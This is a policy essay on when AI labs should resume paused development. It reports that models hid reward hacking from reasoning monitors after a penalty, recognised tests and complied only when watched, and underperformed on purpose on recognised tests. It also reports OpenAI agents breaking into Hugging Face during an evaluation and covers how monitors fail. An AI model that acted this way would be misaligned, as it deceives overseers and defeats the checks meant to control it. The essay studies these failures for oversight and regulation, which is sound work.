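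OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, wording that the company said it had strengthened in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards and OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework covers safeguards against misuse and against misaligned models, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for either.

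### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. The first is that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. German banks had a similar incentive to understate default risk.

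Anthropic's old promise also had exceptions that weakened it. A footnote originally let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A later version let it lower its protections if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case.

Anthropic kept its existing protections, but turned stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months explaining its decisions to continue development and deployment, and a public list of non-binding safety goals. An outside reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but the Risk Reports themselves require independent review only in narrow circumstances.

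The argument against the change is that a public promise made it harder for Anthropic to go ahead without adequate protections. An actual pause would also have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then defends deployment is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

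In favour of the change, they argue that honesty about these constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that each new model added little risk. They were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more positively, largely because of the new reports.

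The argument from honesty is a convincing reason to drop the old promise, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed to give up a stopping rule altogether. It could have promised to pause if its main competitors did the same. After OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later it delayed training its next model anyway. So a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders then cannot judge its decision to resume against an earlier commitment.

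### Rules on pace, and a ban until scientists agree

Two other proposals would take the decision away from individual companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could order a pause on improving frontier models until it has rules under which training can continue. One possible rule would make companies spend 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, most of which they would have to publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors inside the companies could check compliance with either rule, but the Project calls such measures "imperfect proxies" for lower risk.

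It would prefer to limit the risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. The Project's example is a limit of about 1 per cent per company per month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 per cent.

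The Project admits that its limit is enormously high, and compares it with US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It fears that even 1 per cent may be extremely hard to achieve during very rapid progress, and expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates. A share of computing power is much easier to verify, but it restricts a careful company as much as a reckless one.

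A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 sets the most demanding conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A company could not meet these conditions by preparing for a test. But the statement does not specify who would decide when the consensus is broad enough, and scientists who agree on the evidence may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

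The proposals differ in what they ask for and in who would judge it:

| Proposal | Type of criterion | Judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Mainly safeguard | Developers, auditor or regulator | Harder and more varied tests, no pass mark |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Mainly safeguard | OpenAI's management | Tests of safeguards, no stated level of assurance |
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Mainly safeguard | Anthropic | Protections required at each capability level |
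| Government stopgap pause | Neither (ends when new rules are ready) | Government | Under the new rules, computing shares or the age of models |
| Limit on catastrophic risk | Both | Independent assessors | Average of their estimates |
| Ban on superintelligence | Mainly alignment, plus public support | Nobody named | None specified |

### How OpenAI restored access to a long-running model

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had faced a decision about whether to restore some staff members' access to a model that could work independently for very long periods. It had paused their access after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. The company also built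 a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately, and can stop the task until a user has checked it.

OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI described some of the missed actions, but did not say how many situations it had replayed or what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards had caught.

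This is weak evidence for a decision to resume. Even if a monitor catches all of 10 replayed incidents, it could still miss up to 26 per cent of such incidents, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI's monitor missed some. The company also notes that the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong may prove little. The weeks of use afterwards are more informative because the model faced new situations, but OpenAI could count only the failures it noticed.

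OpenAI argues that testing alone can never be enough because test conditions will not perfectly match real use. It favors starting with limited access under close monitoring, pausing or rolling back when something goes wrong, and turning each failure into a new test before widening access. This worked reasonably well here, since limited use revealed problems that the tests had missed and OpenAI could act on them. The approach depends on the company noticing a failure in time and being able to undo it. AI Futures Project argues that evaluation after the event does not work for existential risks because "a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable".

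The decision also covered only one kind of use. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that ran without the safeguards it uses for released products. The replays could not have given any assurance about that evaluation.

### The August pause and the restart

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August and said the largest planned run was still on hold.

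OpenAI was also cautious because it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model, as it had said on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In practice, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and let some of the rest continue. It voluntarily told the US government about its plans, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

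OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its documents give this picture of its decisions that summer:

| Decision | What OpenAI measured | What it published | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore access to the long-running model | Misaligned actions caught in replays | A general result and examples of misses | How many replays were enough, and which misses were tolerable |
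| End the two-week pause | Resistance of research systems to test attacks, and coverage of monitoring | New controls, target response times and the cost of monitoring | Whether each piece of work was secure enough |
| Restart the large run | Model behaviour in smaller training runs and tests | The restart date and test results for Astra | How much evidence of alignment was enough |

Some of the published requirements are specific enough for an auditor to check. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, which an auditor could check too.

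The evidence on alignment is harder to connect to the restart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving a very difficult task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving harmful cybersecurity help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model. These improvements are large, but the restarted run was meant to train future versions of Astra, and further training can change how a model behaves.

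OpenAI's stated condition also changed. On 18 August it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". On 1 September it said it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment, which is a safeguard criterion. OpenAI may have met both conditions, since it published Astra's alignment results in the same document, but it did not say what alignment result would have kept the run on hold.

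### Is the standard circular?

Critics object that companies define when to stop development but say almost nothing about when to restart it. The clearest example is OpenAI's rule for a Critical model, which halts further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also writes that standard and had not published one, so in effect it could resume once it had decided what would be sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its safety framework at the time of the August pause, so it was changing the rules while judging its own work against them.

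Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number (a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one), but OpenAI's Critical threshold is a verbal description, so critics who say that companies put numbers on their triggers but not on their safeguards are only partly right. OpenAI could still test Astra against that description, and experts watched the model find and exploit unknown flaws in a protected browser. No comparable result would show that the safeguards were adequate. The main exception is protection against theft, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five security levels based on the attacker's strength. Those levels do not cover whether the model itself is aligned.

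Leaving the standard open is defensible, because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably and a company could learn to satisfy a badly chosen number without becoming safer. But a published standard need not consist of numbers. The NRC told FirstEnergy what it had to do at Davis-Besse well before approving the restart, although many of the items required judgement. OpenAI could similarly have announced, before it ran the replays, how many it would use and what kinds of miss would keep access closed. OpenAI would still have made the decision, but outsiders could have checked the result against the plan.

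### What OpenAI has proposed since

OpenAI paused training again in late September, less than a month after restarting the large run. Condon reported that the incidents that led to the new pause happened in the summer, so they are not evidence that the August requirements failed.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally as rigorous as a safety case, the structured argument about risk that aviation and nuclear companies use. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the documentation must cover alignment training, the isolation of the model and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety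 and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors should have enough access to verify them. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected training.

This improves on the summer's decisions because it produces a written argument that someone has tried to refute. The guidelines also combine safeguard and alignment criteria. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company says it is still working towards a full safety case. By 23 October, it was describing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume frontier training with stronger defences.

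In November, OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help decide when a model has reached a threshold.

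A shared rule would at least address the competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, is therefore too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. However, OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out. Developers might use a perplexity score to decide when to stop for that check, but they would need another measure to decide whether people can monitor the model well enough to continue.

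## Do AI safety measures already drift from what they stand for?

A company that has paused AI development will probably decide when to resume using measures it already has, such as test scores and monitoring of what a model writes. Some of these measures have already diverged from the outcomes they stand for. The clearest example comes from a training run at Google.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

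Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, often with another model's help, to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might make it pass the tests without fixing the fault. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning, so developers can use the mentions as a proxy for the shortcuts.

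To estimate what happens when training acts on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
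|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and that this number rose to 126, in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack would show a 10 per cent improvement while missing about four times as many hacks as before.

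The case is unusually clear because Google had a second measure, taken from the solutions, and a comparison run. In the comparison run, Google removed the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was causal, since the penalty changed what the model wrote directly, rather than by changing what it did. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training favoured reasoning with fewer mentions.

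Hacking can increase during this kind of training even without the penalty, so the comparison does not show that the penalty caused the rise. The signs of hacking in the solutions are also a proxy, and this was one small run. Even so, the result is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which reproduced earlier experiments with openly available models, reports a similar effect from a different penalty. When the researchers penalised models for moving too far from their original behaviour, the models learned to hack but wrote reasoning about genuinely solving the problem. The researchers also tested models that had learned to hack for wider misalignment, and found egregious cases on some tests but no consistent pattern across all of them. A company that used only one or two tests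 could therefore easily have missed the problem.

A company may also lack the right test when it makes its decision. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

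A safety score can mislead even if nobody trains a model to improve it, because it may mostly measure how capable the model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked for this in 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 per cent. It then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score meant a safer model.

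| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
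| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table tracked capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. On the ethics benchmarks, more capable models were better at recognising what was right but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

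A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, since a model that knows more may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But a company could raise the score just by training a larger model, which can also do more harm. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such a gain in capability as progress on safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

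The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of this in language models. One, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, and the other, root-mean-square calibration error, only 20.1 per cent. To see why, take two models that answer yes-or-no questions. One is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, and the other is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. With confidence c, the average Brier score for such a model is

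c × (1 − c),

which gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

Developers sometimes use a benchmark for a purpose its creators ruled out. The bias benchmark BBQ includes ordinary reading questions for comparison with the questions that test for bias. Results on the comparison questions correlated with capability at 76.8 per cent, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

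The figures in *Safetywashing* are now out of date, and its sample ranged from very small models to much larger ones, which tends to produce higher correlations than comparing a few frontier models would. But the method still applies. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended that the creators of new benchmarks measure and publish that correlation.

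### When a model recognises the test

AI models can respond to signs that someone is testing or watching them, which a tumour in a drug trial cannot do. OpenAI has published examples of an experimental model's reasoning about how its testers might monitor it. In one hypothetical scenario, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. Its reasoning included the question of whether anyone could tell, the statement "they will see I executed code", and the conclusion that it had better comply. A tester would count this as a pass, but the model's reason for complying might not apply if it concluded that nobody was watching.

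Stronger evidence comes from *Why do models task game*, which examines why models exploit flaws in how their work is graded. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended causally on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether it would get points for partial success. Two testers could therefore get different results from the same model on the same task if they gave it different impressions of how closely they would check its work.

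Some invented numbers show how far this could distort a score. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × m.

Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test (m), and recognises 80 per cent of tests (r) and behaves well in them. Testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If the next version has the same m but recognises 96 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2 per cent. The company reports an 80 per cent improvement, although the model is just as likely to misbehave when it does not suspect a test. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error. Testers would also have trouble estimating r, because a model can recognise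 a test without writing that it has.

This is a reason to trust passing results less, but tests are still useful because they can reveal misbehavior even when a model might recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's examples show that models sometimes reason this way, but not how often that changes the result, and the causal finding about oversight concerns only one model.

Testers face the same uncertainty when results improve. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may well have improved, but the report is better evidence of this if the testers found the cheating in the finished work instead of relying on the models' reasoning, and if the newer models were no more likely than older ones to recognise the tests.

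Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure, which many of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing* failed to do. It has ecological validity if it resembles real use closely enough for the result to carry over, and a model that recognises tests undermines this. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that assumes a model cannot recognise a test should lapse once a newer version can.

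### Distorted safety work at Anthropic

Requirements can also shift effort inside a company, even if its models never respond to them. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old requirements in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had distorted the company's safety work. He has an obvious interest in defending the 2026 revision, which dropped the commitment to pause, because he led it and is married to Anthropic's president.

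His most specific example is security. To meet one of the policy's standards, Anthropic focused on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who puts all the effort into the task that earns the bonus. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by sophisticated employees. If it did not, he believes Anthropic probably met it even without the data limits.

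The next standard would have required protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years. The goal was so far off that work towards it lost its urgency. He also says he felt pressure to find that models were below the threshold, though he does not think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

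He counts another requirement from the same policy as a partial success. Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick them into giving forbidden help) when users asked about certain weapons. Meeting the requirement took cooperation between many departments, and he believes the company would not have managed it without the policy. He is less sure that it was worth the effort.

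Nobody can check what Anthropic's security staff would have done under different rules, so this is informed testimony, not a measurement. But even Karnofsky's critics accept some of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects many of their replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who regrets the loss of the original policy's spirit, agrees that sharp thresholds distorted incentives and priorities.

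The critics object mainly to how Anthropic made its promises and what it put in their place. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had warned them that it could not achieve security against state-backed hackers, and they dismissed the warning. Mowshowitz argues that the old policy relied on public anger over broken promises for enforcement, and that a list of aspirations will not provoke as much anger. Chris Painter of METR fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Karnofsky replies that the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews still motivates people, particularly when they can reach the goal.

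Karnofsky makes a good case against impossible targets but a weaker one against binding targets, because the jailbreak requirement came from the same policy and, by his own account, achieved something. His alternative, a public roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals, could also distort priorities, because it favours work that a company can expect to finish. In November 2026 Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's roadmap, which is meant to cover some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. This may be because Anthropic cannot predict what alignment research will achieve, but measurability bias would produce the same gap.

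### Which measures have held up?

Written reasoning remained fairly reliable in Google's comparison run. Before the penalty took effect in the other run, the model mentioned almost nine out of ten of its hacks. Google knew this only because it also checked the solutions for hacking. The result supports using written reasoning to monitor a model as long as developers don't train on that reasoning, but it comes from one small experiment.

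Root-mean-square calibration error also did well in *Safetywashing* because it had little correlation with accuracy in either language models or image classifiers. A company therefore could not improve it much just by building a more accurate model. The check was independent of the calibration measure, but it showed only that the measure captured something separate from accuracy.

Safeguards can be measured more directly by how much work outsiders need to defeat them. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute took many months to develop a jailbreak that worked across many requests. Another tester reports finding a weakness in Anthropic's biological safeguards in roughly 40 hours of work, and the company then fixed it. A developer cannot improve this measure by merely making a safeguard look stronger, but the result depends heavily on who attacks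 it and what they try to obtain.

Researchers are also looking for evidence of hacking inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. It describes probes, small programs that read this signal while the model works and do not depend on what the model writes. But a model trained to satisfy the probes might learn to hack without producing the signal, much as Google's model learned to hack without mentioning it. Researchers could test this by training one model with the probes as part of its reward and another without them, then counting the hacks in each model's solutions.

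Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, may offer a more general method. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. If the framework works for traits such as unmentioned hacking, developers could find out during training whether a penalty is reducing the behaviour or only the evidence of it.

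## Which features of the three cases carry over to AI, and which do not?

AI developers' measures have begun to fail in ways that a drug or bank regulator would recognise. But the repairs in those industries relied on conditions that may not exist in AI. Drug regulators can compare a marker with thousands of deaths, for instance, while nobody has yet seen the kind of AI catastrophe that a pause is meant to prevent. The four domains compare like this:

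| | Drugs | Banks | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When and how often the outcome appears | Within months or years, in many patients | Rarely, then many failures at once | Severe accidents are very rare | Small incidents often, catastrophe never so far |
| Randomised trials | Yes | No | No | Possible for everyday behaviour, not for catastrophe |
| Who computes the measure | Company, with the regulator reviewing the data | Often the bank | Owner and inspectors | Mostly the developer |
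| Whether the thing measured responds to measurement | Disease does not, patients may | Loans do not, bankers do | Steel does not, staff do | The model and its developer both may |
| Speed of change | Drug stays the same, treatments shift over years | Years, faster in trading | Decades | Weeks to months |
| Errors shared across firms | Within a class of drugs | Widely | Within a reactor design | Probably widely |
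| Who pays for a stoppage | Patients and the company | Borrowers and shareholders | Mainly the owner | Developer and users, with rivals gaining |
| Whether a mistaken approval can be reversed | Yes, but slowly | Partly, with public money | Yes, until an accident | Access yes, a stolen or escaped model no |

### Counting outcomes

Drug regulation has the best method for checking a proxy, which is to compare effects on the marker with effects on patients across many randomised trials. The method needs many outcomes, and even the bone density study, with more than 120,000 patients, gave an imprecise estimate. Bank researchers had no trials, but they could compare dozens of large banks that failed with others that survived. Nuclear regulators have had even less evidence, and for catastrophic AI risk there are no outcomes to compare.

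Dozens of resumptions without a catastrophe would not show that the risk is low. Suppose developers resume paused work 50 times without a catastrophe, and each resumption carries the same independent risk p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which stays above 5 per cent as long as p is below about 5.8 per cent. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk of 5 per cent per resumption, which no aviation or nuclear regulator would accept. Lowering the 5.8 per cent limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 resumptions without a catastrophe.

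The drug method does carry over to smaller harms. A developer can train a model with and without a penalty and count the shortcuts each version takes, as Google did in its comparison run. This works like a small controlled trial but is faster than one in patients. With enough runs, researchers could learn whether a monitoring score predicts cheating. They would still need to know whether less cheating means less risk of catastrophe, which no trial can establish.

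Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when they use minor equipment failures to judge the risk of a meltdown, but they can draw on engineering knowledge of how a leak might lead to core damage. Even with that knowledge, the NRC produced a flawed estimate for Davis-Besse that ignored corrosion. AI developers have no comparably tested account of how a small incident would grow into a large one.

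People also agree less about what to measure in AI. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, calls the drug regulator's task comparatively straightforward because a drug has "an agreed-upon end point". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes the same comparison with clinical end points and airworthiness standards. This probably matters less for resuming development than for AI regulation in general. People who disagree about what makes a chatbot useful can still agree that it should not help anyone build a biological weapon, although they have no agreed measure of alignment.

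### Developers that grade themselves

The bank case carries over closely to AI developers that assess their own models. Large banks built the models that set their capital requirements, and supervisors struggled to tell which of several defensible models was right. AI developers similarly choose their tests, run them and decide what to publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that in the company's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

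Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, develops the comparison in most detail. Mehta wants a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do, modelled on banks' risk-weighted assets:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. Models with higher scores would need more testing, more audits and tighter controls.

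Someone has to choose A and R, much as someone has to choose a risk weight. If a model has C = 100 and A = 0.8, and its developer sets its reach, R, at 0.5, the score is 40. If the developer argues for 0.1, the same model scores 8. A completely isolated model would otherwise score almost zero, like a government bond under the 1988 banking rules, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models. Mehta expects developers to game the scores and calls the parallel with banks "exact".

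The banking case is a good guide to AI developers' incentives but a poorer guide to how regulators might catch developers who act on them, largely for reasons Mehta gives. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor has something to check even when the risk weights are doubtful. No equivalent equation exists for AI capability. Investors and lenders also reprice a bank's risk continuously, though they did it badly before 2008, and nobody does this for the danger posed by an AI developer. Regulators could use the leverage ratio to cross-check banks' models because total assets are fairly hard to understate. Total computing power is also fairly easy to measure, but it reveals little about whether a model is aligned.

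Like the banks, Chubu Electric assessed its own risk, and it discarded the earthquake simulations that did not suit it. An AI developer could do something similar by testing many versions of a safeguard and reporting only the best result. The effect of such incentives has been measured in banking, where German banks gave lower risk estimates when their capital requirements depended on those estimates. No one has made a similar comparison for AI developers.

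Outside assessors reduce the problem only if they are independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Brundage and colleagues also note that people believe a financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors undertake a more modest job.

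Giving the task to a government does not necessarily solve this problem. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check.

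*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine regulated fields, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Advanced AI has all of these features. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, while private auditors under public oversight could do much of the governance and security auditing.

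### A measured object that can recognise a test

In bank and nuclear regulation, inspection can change how the people involved behave, but it does not change the quality of a loan or stop steel from corroding. Most of the trouble in banking and at nuclear plants arose from how those people responded. With AI, both the developer and the model may respond to being tested.

Drug researchers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. Patients may feel better, or say they do, because they know they are being treated. Researchers therefore conceal who gets the drug, as they did in the heart rhythm trial. This works because the pills look the same. An AI tester can try to make a test look like ordinary use, but a capable model may notice differences that the tester missed.

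The model may also underperform on purpose. Mehta cites experiments in which frontier models did this on tests they recognised. A low score is a pass in a test for dangerous capabilities, so a model that underperformed would make its developer more likely to resume development.

Nothing measured in the three sectors can detect a test and behave differently during it, but car regulation offers a precedent. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on until the test ended. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Engineers had written that software for the purpose, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model has learned to detect. The remedy is also harder to copy for AI, because observing a paused model in real use requires resuming at least some of the work first.

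### Faster change and shared mistakes

A drug company sells the same molecule for decades, and most of a reactor changes little between refuellings, but Mehta puts AI's capability cycles at weeks to quarters. The effort to validate bone density as a proxy took twelve years. If validating a proxy for AI took as long, developers would have replaced the models it described many times by the end. Validation would have to rely on features that persist from one generation of models to the next, and researchers do not yet know which features those are.

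*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that governments should regulate companies rather than individual models, because "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". A company's research practices and internal processes do last longer than its latest model. But regulating companies shifts the assessment towards safety culture, which was among the hardest things for inspectors to judge at Davis-Besse.

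Speed matters less if different companies make different mistakes, since one may notice what another has missed. Banks made the same mistake, buying similar mortgage securities with similarly low risk weights. Mehta lists reasons AI developers could also make the same mistakes, including similar model designs, overlapping training data, the same cloud providers and tests, and staff who move between companies.

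Suppose three developers each test a similar dangerous model, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing the danger. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if the tests fail independently, but once in 10 if the developers use the same test with the same blind spot. A common standard makes companies easier to compare, but it also makes such joint failures more likely.

This is a good argument for drawing on bank regulation to assess the AI industry as a whole, as well as individual models. However, there is still little evidence that AI developers' errors are linked. Mehta acknowledges that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure connections between banks, and that no equivalent measurements exist for AI.

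### Who pays for stopping, and who pays for a mistake?

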